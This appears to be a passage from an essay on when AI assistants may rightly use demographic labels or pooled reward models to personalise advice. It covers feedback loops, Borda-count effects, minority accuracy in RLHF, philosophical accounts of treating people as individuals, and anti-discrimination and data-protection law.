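To use invented numbers, if one in ten people who get the wrong option in each round comes to accept it, the system records them as preferring it. In the first round, the 40% of older users who don't prefer X get it anyway. A tenth of them accept it, so recorded support for X among older users rises from 60% to 64%. Support among younger users similarly falls from 40% to 36%. The gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 28 in the first round, 35 in the second and 42 in the third. After ten rounds, it is 72 points.

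With two equal groups like these, R² is the square of the gap, so it also rises, from 0.04 to 0.17 in three rounds. A developer who repeated the original regression would find that age explained about four times as much of the variance in preferences as before, and could easily take this as proof that using age had been right.

The recorded gap between groups can grow even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose one in ten people who get the wrong option stops using the system. The people who remain are increasingly those who fit their group's average, and the gap among them grows from 20 points to 25, then 30, then 35.

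Letting people correct the system limits how much the gap can grow. Suppose that each round, one in ten wrongly served users still comes to accept the option, while half object and the system saves their choice. The gap can then never exceed about 33 points, because soon almost no users are still being wrongly served.

All of this depends on the one-in-ten rate, which could be much lower, or even negative if unwanted advice makes people dislike an option more. A developer can measure the rate by having the system recommend one of the two options at random to a small share of each group and later ask those users which they prefer. Any difference in preferences between the users who got X and those who got the other option is an effect of the recommendation. The developer can't measure this effect from ordinary logs, because all older users got the same recommendation.

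### A pooled reward model is also a group statistic

An alternative to using group labels is to train one reward model on everyone's comparisons. The system then treats both groups alike, but it still relies on a population statistic, which depends on who supplied the comparisons and how the training combines them.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. The paper proves that, when hidden context is present, the standard Bradley–Terry method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others.

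This can produce a surprising winner. Suppose the possible recommendations to the woman with the ageing father are:

- A: take him in.
- B: move him to a care home nearby.
- C: move him to a care home in another city.

Suppose 60% of raters rank them A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The win rates are:

| Option | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
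| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most raters put A first. If we fit the Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of each comparison, it predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. The model gives each option a single score, so B's unanimous win over C also raises its predicted support against A.

Without the distant care home, A would win by 60% to 40%. An option that nobody ranks first can therefore decide which of the other two wins. The model being trained usually writes the answers that raters compare, so whose view prevails can depend on which alternatives it happens to write.

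Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer the distant care home to the nearby one, B's average would fall to 40%, and A would win. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe two rules under which nobody can gain by lying. The first decides each choice between two answers by a vote, and the second follows the preferences of one randomly chosen person. If the system draws that person from the user's own group, the second rule is the same as recommending in proportion and loses the same amount of accuracy.

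The Borda result assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Changing these assumptions changes the conclusion, sometimes for the worse. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Xiao and colleagues showed that the method respects majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison. But if an answer's score has to be a weighted sum of its features, the method can rank an answer below one that every rater considers worse, a result by Ge and colleagues described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The proof uses two almost identical answers, so it shows only that this can happen, and it's hard to say how often real reward models overrule a majority.

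Following the majority isn't always desirable either. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If 80% of students lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain ten, mentioning it has an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but 80% of students would prefer a response that leaves it out.

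Comparisons record which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers correctly by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. The pooled score gives the right ranking if disagreement follows the same pattern for every answer. It fails for the Pell Grant because opinions on that topic are unusually lopsided.

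This is a good reason not to assume that a system without labels is neutral. Knowing a student's income would help the chatbot decide whether to mention the grant, though asking whether she needs financial aid would probably help more. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. The range can show a developer that there is disagreement a single score would obscure, although it doesn't identify who disagrees.

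### What happens to a minority in the pool

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured how well a single reward model predicts a minority's choices. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences and varied how many of each were in the training data. The last column of the table weights each group's accuracy by its share of the training users.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Weighted accuracy |
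|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

At 10:1, the reward model was worse than chance (50%) for the minority. Most of the minority's loss in accuracy had already happened at 2:1. Weighted accuracy was practically the same at 10:1 as with equal groups, so a developer who tracked only that figure would have missed the problem.

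Simulated users make the effect look larger than it would be for most demographic groups, because they follow their group's preference much more consistently than real members do. In the age example, a model that always followed older users' majority would still match the preferences of 40% of younger users, while one that followed younger users' own majority would match only 60%. A pooled model can hurt a small group badly if its members mostly agree with each other and disagree with everyone else, but few demographic groups are like that on most questions.

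### Training on feedback from real groups

If pooling feedback hides a minority's preferences, a developer could train a separate model on each group's feedback. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects a model's behaviour. In the study, 1,095 people in the US and Germany rated AI responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men tended to rate the same responses as less toxic than women did, and Black participants tended to rate them as more emotionally aware than White participants did. The paper reports these differences as 18% and 44%, respectively. Given the type of regression, these are probably changes in odds rather than in the ratings themselves.

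The researchers then used DPO to train seven small and medium-sized models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. GPT-4o mini scored the results:

- Models trained on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's.
- Models trained on liberals' feedback scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'.
- Models trained on White participants' feedback scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on Black participants'.

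For comparison, training on everybody's ratings cut toxicity by 0.242 and raised emotional awareness by 0.083, so the choice of group made a fairly small difference to toxicity but a substantial one to emotional awareness. The effects did not appear to spread from one quality to the other. For example, training on women's rather than men's toxicity ratings did not significantly change a model's emotional awareness.

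Black and conservative raters gave the original responses higher marks for emotional awareness, so training on their feedback probably did less to change the models. This doesn't mean that their feedback makes models less emotionally aware. GPT-4o mini also scored every model by the same standard. Its judgments matched those of human experts 85% of the time, but that doesn't show that they match each group's. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might well seem more emotionally aware to Black users than one trained on White participants' ratings. To test this fairly, members of each group would have to rate both models.

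These effects show that a group's ratings can carry over into a model's behaviour. To show that training widens group differences, a study would also have to find a larger gap between the models than between the raters, measured on the same scale. Agreement about toxicity within each group was also low, between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a "model of women's preferences" was trained on ratings from women who often disagreed.

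How a developer handles that disagreement may matter more than whose feedback they use. The table shows how much toxicity fell when Ali and colleagues combined the same ratings in different ways.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

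This is partly due to the amount of data. Raters disagreed about 85% of the time, so the last method discarded most of the responses. But averaging and using one rater's rating both left one rating per response, and averaging worked much better, almost as well as keeping all the ratings. An average keeps some information about people who disagree, which a majority vote discards before training. However, this test measured only toxicity, and lower toxicity doesn't necessarily mean better representation of minority views.

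Berber and Oğuztüzün tested whether pooled training benefits some people more than others. They created 5,000 imaginary people with demographics and personalities modelled on US data. A language model then played each person and stated which response they would prefer to each of ten everyday problems, such as job loss or conflict with relatives. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on all 50,000 preferences, then had a language model score, from 0 to 1, how closely Llama's answers matched each person's preferences.

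The largest difference was between types of problem, with an improvement 0.075 smaller for social and relationship problems than for financial and employment ones. The regression implies that answers to social problems matched people's preferences slightly less well after training than before. Advice about an ageing father would be closer to the social problems, so this would be worrying if it also held for real people.

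The improvement differed very little between groups. Each step up in education added 0.0008 to it, or about 0.006 across all nine levels, from little schooling to a doctorate. For social problems alone, the difference across the full range of education was about 0.015. Age, income and occupation had no significant effect on the improvement. With a sample of 50,000, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, though Berber and Oğuztüzün describe the education result as a compounding advantage.

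The null results aren't very reassuring about real people, either, because a language model generated the preferences from demographic profiles. Models often make members of a group too alike or get the differences between groups wrong. Llama 3 also both wrote the answers and scored them. The experiment is better evidence of how a language model portrays these people than of who benefits from preference training.

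### Protecting the worst-served group

Some methods try to protect minorities during training by improving the result for whichever group is currently doing worst. Chakraborty and colleagues' version, MaxMin-RLHF, doesn't need demographic labels:

1. The developer starts with several reward models and assigns each user to the one that best predicts their choices.
2. Each reward model trains on the choices of its own users. The program repeats the assignment and training until the groups settle.
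3. The program finds the group whose reward model gives the assistant the lowest expected score.
4. It trains the assistant to do better for that group, then checks again which group is worst off.

In one small test, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. With a larger model, MaxMin-RLHF's answers suited the minority better than the original model's 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 45% to 46% for ordinary training on a 10:1 mix of majority and minority data. The majority did no worse. Each figure comes from only 50 prompts, so it could be off by about 14 points either way, but the minority did better in all three datasets.

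These are favourable cases because the groups' wishes were compatible. A review can be both positive and short, but the woman's father can't live both with her and in a care home. When groups want opposite things, protecting the smaller one can mean that far fewer users overall get the answer they want. Suppose 90% of users want A, 10% want B, and one model has to serve them all without knowing who is who. Always answering A is right for 90% of users. The policy that is best for the worst-off group gives each answer half the time, so it is right only 50% of the time.

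Ramesh and colleagues apply a similar idea to labelled groups. Their method, Group Robust Preference Optimization, puts the group's name in the prompt and gives more weight in training to groups whose preferences the model has predicted badly. (It is unrelated to Group Preference Optimization, which predicts a group's survey answers.) They tested their method on an old 2-billion-parameter model with survey data from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It improved accuracy for the country where accuracy was lowest and reduced the differences between countries. They acknowledge that it offers little advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and their preferences are about equally hard to learn.

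The training data could make differences within a country worse. For each question, the country's most popular answer was always the winner, and a random other answer was the loser. An answer with 51% support was therefore treated the same as one with 95% support, and minority views appeared only as answers to avoid. The version of the method used in this test also trains towards the same margin between winner and loser for every pair. If the training data had made an answer with 60% support the winner in 60% of its pairs and the loser in the other 40%, the target margin would have been a fifth as large. A higher score for the worst-served country meant that the model had become better at choosing that country's majority answer.

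In the age example, giving each group its more likely option serves older and younger users equally well, because the system is right about 60% of each group. No policy that uses only the age label can do better for either group. A method that protects the worst-served age group would therefore leave the 100-point gap in treatment unchanged, and the system would still be wrong about the 40% of each group who prefer the other option.

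Grouping people by their choices, as MaxMin-RLHF does, would at least identify the dissenters, by separating people who want X from people who don't. But a single model that has to protect both groups without knowing which one a user belongs to could only give each option half the time, which is right for 50% of users. To do better, it would need evidence from each new user about which group she belongs to.

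A developer can compromise between maximising the average and protecting only the worst-off. Ramesh and colleagues describe a setting that trades one against the other, and Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise average welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. In the example with 90% who want A and 10% who want B, a developer could require the model to be right for the minority at least 20% of the time. The model would then give B in a fifth of its answers, and overall accuracy would fall from 90% to 74%, rather than to 50%. But a limit on harm to groups protects only the groups that the developer has defined. If those are older and younger users, the system can meet the limit and still give the wrong recommendation to every older woman who would rather not take her father in.

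## Judging whether the use is justified

Suppose the assistant knows only the woman's age and correctly estimates that 60% of people her age would take in a parent. If it advises her on that basis, she could still complain that it should have considered what she thinks, and that the accuracy of the estimate is irrelevant.

Other people also object to being judged by their group. *Differences That Make a Difference*, a discussion of profiling by algorithms, imagines an ambitious young woman who has never considered leaving work to raise children and asks an employer not to judge her by her group. A textbook chapter, *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, describes a defendant who fully intends to appear in court, but whom a computer system rates as likely to miss his date because of how people like him behaved. Hinsch points out in *Fairness and Non-Discrimination* that people who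 rely on such statistics need not be prejudiced or mistaken. If they wrong anyone, the explanation must be something other than bad statistics.

### The claim to be treated as an individual

The simplest explanation, that judging people by their group is always wrong, seems too broad. *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly, 2018) gives the example of a five-year-old who has lost her mother in a grocery store and expects someone in a uniform to help her. She has judged a stranger by an apparent group, and it is hard to believe that she did anything wrong. If all such judgments were wrong, an assistant would also be wrong to give temperatures in Celsius to a user in France.

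Two philosophers have proposed narrower principles. In 2011, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed that we treat someone as an individual if and only if we use all the relevant information reasonably available to us, including statistics, in deciding how to treat them. On this view, an assistant that ignored the woman's earlier remarks about her family would fail to treat her as an individual, and one that ignored her age might fail too.

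Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, starts from autonomy, the capacity to shape one's own life. His account has two conditions, which Beeghly quotes:

- The character condition requires us to give reasonable weight to evidence of how a person has used her autonomy to shape her life, if that evidence is relevant and reasonably available.
- The agency condition applies to judgments about a person's choices. We must not make them in a way that disparages her capacity to choose.

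The character condition covers evidence like the woman's decision to move abroad. In a later article, *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Eidelson compares ignoring such choices to judging a work of art while disregarding everything the artist did to the raw materials.

Beeghly illustrates the agency condition with two ways of predicting that a woman at a party will pick up a baby. One person thinks that biology compels women to love babies, which treats her as having no say. Another thinks only that women tend to love babies, which leaves room for her to decide. An assistant can fail this condition through its wording alone, by telling a user "at your age, you'll feel you have to keep a parent at home" instead of "many people your age prefer to keep a parent at home," which leaves the user a choice.

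Neither principle forbids the assistant from using her age. Eidelson argues that respect for someone's individuality can require us to consider certain facts, but never requires us to ignore true and relevant ones. It can even require us to consider group membership. For example, if racial bias has distorted an applicant's school record, a reader who ignores her race will misjudge what she achieved.

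The two principles can lead to different judgments when a label predicts well. Lippert-Rasmussen's wording gives no special status to a person's choices, so a developer who cares only about accuracy could satisfy it while letting a strongly predictive label outweigh them. Eidelson's principle requires the system to give those choices reasonable weight even then. The models that Wang, Shan and Ku tested would probably fail Eidelson's condition, because their predictions followed a stranger's demographic record even when the prompt contained eight true answers from the person.

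Beeghly doubts that either principle can explain everything wrong with stereotyping. Someone who judges a cup in her cupboard without using all the available information wrongs nobody, so Lippert-Rasmussen's principle needs a further reason why we owe this care to people. Both principles also depend on what information is reasonably available. Beeghly describes a bigot on a bus who passes a gay rights protest and thinks the protesters are degenerates. He can't get off to talk to them, and he grew up in a sect that kept other views from him. Both principles might excuse him, although he plainly does something wrong. She concludes that the objection has force only when it rests on a deeper one, such as disrespect, and that it covers only some cases. A developer therefore can't defend a demeaning guess by saying that the system used all the information it had.

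### Schauer's reply

Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, denies that people have a general claim to be treated as individuals. He writes that the belief that it is wrong to rely on sound but imperfect generalisations "may not even be plausible" (quoted in Beeghly). His best-known example is pit bulls, which many American towns banned after a series of attacks in the 1980s. The Harvard Gazette (2003) reports that owners thought it unjust to stigmatise good-natured dogs because of a vicious few. Schauer replied that some breeds are more likely to attack, so the law can reasonably single them out.

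The owners wanted towns to judge each dog by its own behaviour. A town could test every dog with a child-sized doll, but a dog that attacked the doll might not usually be aggressive. The test would also be useless unless dogs that attack dolls tend to attack children. The test would replace a generalisation about breeds with a more informative one about behaviour, but it would cost a lot more.

Evidence about the woman herself also relies on generalisations about people. She said that she moved abroad partly to get away from her family. This suggests that she would prefer the care home, but only because people who say such things tend to prefer it. Even her four earlier answers predict a fifth only if people are fairly consistent. So a developer can't tell good predictions from bad ones by whether they rely on generalisations.

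Schauer also defends generalisations as practical. "Decision-making by generalization is the stock in trade of the insurance industry," he told Harvard Magazine (*Profiling, Good and Bad*, 2004), adding that most people accept this when they buy car insurance. In his 2003 book, *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, he argues that formulas are often at least as accurate as case-by-case judgment, because people weigh evidence idiosyncratically. He gives the prediction of reoffending as an example.

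That argument supports formulas over hunches, but it doesn't support labels over answers. A formula can use both, and the evidence so far suggests that one relevant answer usually reduces error more than a demographic label does. Schauer's reply also depends on the price of better evidence. Testing every dog in a town is expensive, whereas an assistant can ask the woman a question in one sentence. If her answer would settle the matter, the assistant should ask whenever

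chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

A guess based on her age has a 40% chance of being wrong. Even if a wrong recommendation wasted only one eight-hour day, guessing would waste an average of 0.4 × 480 = 192 minutes of her time, while reading and answering a question would take perhaps half a minute. The reasoning used to defend a ban on pit bulls therefore gives almost no support for an assistant's guessing about her father.

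### Groups with a history of subordination

Schauer himself rejects some generalisations that are statistically sound. He accepts that Middle Eastern appearance would help airports identify passengers for closer screening, but opposes using it because he expects staff to rely too much on such a conspicuous trait. Using it would also burden one group of young men, whereas doing without it would only make everyone arrive earlier. He also opposes discrimination based on accurate generalisations about gender, such as an Idaho law's preference for men over women as administrators of dead people's estates. Even if men did know more about business when the law was written, this was because society had discouraged women from learning it.

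Philosophers disagree about why such cases are worse. For Moreau, unfair subordination is one of three ways of failing to treat someone as an equal, along with infringing her right to deliberative freedom and denying her basic goods. Moreau holds that subordination alone is enough to make discrimination wrong. On a view like this, equally accurate labels can differ morally. Suppose an assistant wrongly labels 40% of left-handed users and 40% of female users as uninterested in management. The left-handed users will probably never meet this mistake again, but the women may also meet it at school, at work and at the bank. A woman can easily correct the assistant, but it is much harder for her to correct everyone else who makes the same assumption.

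Whether the use is justified also depends on its social meaning. Eidelson distinguishes basic disrespect from the kind that depends on convention, such as raising a middle finger. He argues that a modest inference from someone's race isn't disrespectful in the basic sense unless it displaces evidence of that person's own choices. It may still express disrespect because of how people have come to understand such inferences. An assistant that tells a user "I suggested this neighbourhood because you're Black" may insult him even if the prediction was careful. Hiding the reason wouldn't make the use more acceptable, because he couldn't object to it. If a developer would be embarrassed to display the reason, they should take that as evidence against using the label.

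### What group data have in their favour

Removing demographic labels doesn't make a system neutral. Default models already match some groups better than others, and a pooled reward model can favour the majority. A system might therefore serve a user from a small group better if it uses a demographic label she has chosen to provide.

A coarse label can also be less intrusive than individual evidence. Millions of people share an age bracket, but each value profile Poole and Jahanbakhsh used describes what matters to one person. The participants' consent terms did not allow the researchers to publish the raw profiles. They consider such profiles sensitive personal data and call for informed, revocable consent, whether the developer collects the profiles with a questionnaire or infers them from behaviour. Consent to saving chat history is probably not enough, because few people who save old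 conversations expect a system to infer how much they care about status or tradition. If a user withdraws consent, the developer has to delete the inferred profile as well as the questionnaire answers.

Value profiles also make persuasion easier, because advice that fits a person's values is likely to be more convincing. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that somebody who wants to influence that person could use the same profile. If a chain of care homes paid for the assistant, the assistant could stress independence to one woman and safety to another, and recommend the same home to both. Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that no change to the method can remove this risk, because personalisation works partly by being persuasive. They suggest safeguards such as telling users when a system has tailored content to their values. Group labels allow the same manipulation, but less effectively, because they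 reveal less about each person.

The need to answer new users is a limited argument for using group data, because an assistant can often give an answer that doesn't depend on the user's values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh sampled 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found a conflict between values in 25% of the requests for personal advice. Their system doesn't change the answer when no value is relevant to the request. A developer could apply the same rule to age or gender labels, and most requests would then not involve them.

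### Preferences shaped by constraint

Suppose the 60% comes from a country where few families can afford a care home. A third of the people who say they would take a parent in might choose a good home if they could pay for it. Only 40% of older people would then favour taking a parent in, reversing the majority. The survey correctly recorded what people would do, but an assistant that uses the 60% to advise a woman who can afford either option will probably guess her preference wrong.

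The judgment gets harder when constraint also changes what people want. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. For example, someone who has never had a realistic chance of a career may come to say, sincerely, that she doesn't want one. In his account of autonomy, Eidelson distinguishes having the capacity to choose from having a life that is partly one's own making, and he notes that very limited options can leave a person with the first but not the second. In that case, her past choices are weaker evidence of who she is.

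Group averages are especially likely to reflect people's constraints, because members of a group often share them. If women in one country have mostly been responsible for caring for parents, their preference for home care may partly reflect that arrangement. An assistant that recommends home care to women because of this preference helps maintain the arrangement, and later surveys may then seem to confirm the recommendation.

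Individual evidence has the same weakness, though, and an assistant that overrode a woman's stated wishes because it thought her culture had shaped them would also be insulting her. Eidelson thinks people can be free despite social influence, provided they can still examine and revise their values. The assistant can help her do this by asking about the constraint directly: "Would you still want him to live with you if a good home nearby cost you nothing?" Asking this treats her as the authority on her own wishes and gives her a reason to think about them. A survey can include the same question.

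### What the law restricts

Most law allows some classification of people by group. *Generalizing Disability*, a review of Schauer's book, describes an influential 1949 article in which Joseph Tussman and Jacobus tenBroek objected to classification only when it lacked empirical support or relied on a legally prohibited characteristic. The second objection matters more here because it applies even when the statistics are sound.

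The clearest American example is *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department made female employees pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted that generalisation but held that the practice violated Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. Many women die younger than the average man, and each of them had paid more for extra years of pension she would never receive. Eidelson quotes a later opinion, under which employers may not treat employees "as simply components of a racial, religious, sexual, or national class".

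American courts apply a similar principle to governments. Eidelson describes *Powers v. Ohio* (1991), in which the Supreme Court ruled that a prosecutor may not use race as a proxy for a juror's likely bias. Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that all groups tend to have particular sympathies and that acting on this implies no dishonour. In *Miller v. Johnson* (1995), the Court called it demeaning to assume that voters of one race think alike. An assistant that inferred political opinions from race would be making the same kind of assumption. But the constitutional rule binds governments and Title VII covers employment, so neither directly covers a private company's chatbot advising a member of the public about her father. The constitutional rule could apply if a city used the chatbot to allocate services, and Title VII could apply if an employer used it to decide who gets training.

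The EU's Court of Justice reached a result like *Manhart* for insurance. In *Test-Achats* (2011), it struck down an exemption that had let insurers set premiums and benefits by sex when they had accurate data. The ruling took effect in December 2012. It concerns sex and insurance, so it doesn't prohibit prices based on age or govern a chatbot's advice. The directive behind the case prohibits sex discrimination in goods and services more generally. A chatbot that offered women a worse service might breach it, but it is much less clear whether giving women different career suggestions would count as worse service.

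The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their preferences, interests or behaviour. An assistant that uses a woman's age to predict what she wants is therefore profiling her. This is legal if the company has a lawful basis and tells her about it, and in many cases she has a right to object. A stricter rule covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. An automated loan refusal would fall under this rule, but ordinary advice that she is free to ignore probably would not.

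The GDPR restricts some information much more tightly, including data that reveal a person's ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation. Companies may not process such data unless an exception applies, and for a commercial assistant the obvious exception is explicit consent. In 2022, the Court of Justice ruled that this protection extends to data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, as a spouse's name can reveal sexual orientation. This is a serious problem for systems that infer a user's ethnicity from the food she mentions. Age, gender and country of residence are not on the list, but a detailed value profile could easily reveal religious or political beliefs. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the rules on sensitive data and automated decisions, so developers should check the text in force.

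The EU AI Act's ban on biometric categorisation is narrow. Since February 2025, it has prohibited systems that use people's biometric data, such as their faces or voices, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. A voice assistant that guessed a user's religion from her accent could break this rule, but a chatbot that guessed it from the content of her typed messages would not. The GDPR would still apply to the chatbot. The ban also doesn't cover inferring age or gender. Separate bans in the Act cover manipulative techniques and the exploitation of people's age, disability or social or economic situation, but only when these distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. These bans might cover the worst uses of a value profile, but would not cover most ordinary sales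 tactics.

### Units, careers and religion

Suppose 95% of users in a country use Celsius, and an assistant has to choose a temperature scale for a user there. If a wrong guess wastes about ten seconds, guessing Celsius wastes 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 seconds per user on average, while asking might take every user five seconds. The assistant should therefore guess. The choice of scale doesn't affect anyone's social standing, and a user can see a wrong guess immediately and correct it with a word. The assistant should then keep using the corrected scale.

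A country label can justify telling a user that her bank will be closed for a public holiday. It gives much weaker support for asking how she plans to celebrate, because that question assumes she does celebrate, which may be a guess about her religion. The label should also describe where she is now, not where she was born, because public holidays depend on location.

Suppose 40% of women and 20% of men would prefer part-time work. The gap is large, but full-time work is still the better guess for both groups. An assistant that recommends part-time jobs to women because women are twice as likely as men to want them would be wrong about 60% of women.

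If 60% of women preferred part-time work, the label "woman" would change an assistant's best guess about a user's preferred hours, but the case against using it would still be strong. Some of those women might want longer hours if they had affordable childcare. Women who don't fit the average have also long been told that they should. And the assistant can ask how many hours someone wants to work. An ambitious woman who doesn't want an employer to judge her by her group has equally good reason not to want her career adviser to do so.

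Gender can still be relevant to career advice. If a user says she is pregnant and asks about leave, the assistant needs that fact to explain her rights. If she mentions that her manager describes her as "abrasive", research on how managers review women may help her interpret the comment. This resembles Eidelson's point about applicants whose records reflect racial bias. The assistant would use gender to understand her circumstances and wouldn't need to guess her ambitions.

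**Moral advice by stated religion.** A user writes that she is Catholic and asks whether she may move her father into a care home. She raised her religion herself, in connection with this decision, so it is evidence about her as an individual. An assistant that ignored it would probably violate Eidelson's character condition, because faith is one of the main ways people shape their lives.

However, the assistant can't tell from her statement what she believes about care homes. It could easily confuse her own view with what her church teaches or what most of its members think, and all three can differ. She may want help applying the teaching, or she may already know it and be deciding whether she can live with breaking it. The assistant can explain how Catholic thinkers have approached duties to parents, note where they disagree, and ask how much weight she wants to give their views. It shouldn't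 look up the majority view among Catholics and present it as hers.

How widely her statement should be used also depends on the context in which she made it. If she mentioned her religion six months ago while asking for a Lent recipe, using it now to shape advice about contraception would probably surprise her, and in the EU, storing it for that purpose would normally require her explicit consent. Religious language can also be unusually persuasive to a believer, so there is reason to tell her that the answer takes her faith into account. Some information should not depend on religion at all. For example, a woman who says her husband hits her needs to know where to get help, whatever most members of her faith think about divorce.

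### Conditions for responsible use

These cases suggest conditions that a developer can check for each combination of label and question:

- The label makes answers better for the people who carry it, compared with the same system without it. An improvement for users on average is not enough.
- Asking would cost the user more than an occasional wrong guess. This will often be true for units of measurement and almost never for a parent's care.
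- Anything the user says about her own preference overrides the label. The developer has tested this by giving the system false labels alongside true answers.
- The system shows the user which assumption it made, and she can change it in a few words. It doesn't ask for identification unless somebody's safety depends on the label.
- For groups with a history of subordination, the system doesn't use the label to guess what someone wants from work, money or family life. It may use the label to explain rights, risks or bias that the user asks about or has described.
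- The survey behind the estimate asked what people would choose if they could afford every option, or the developer has some other reason to think that constraint doesn't explain the answer.
- The user has explicitly agreed to any storage or inference of sensitive traits, including value profiles that reveal them. When she withdraws her agreement, the system's answers change as well as its records.
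- The label may affect the order, wording and examples in an answer. It doesn't remove options, alter facts or withhold safety information.
- Nobody uses the label or profile to advance an interest that conflicts with the user's. A sponsor who wants to sell her a place in a care home doesn't get to know how much she values her independence.
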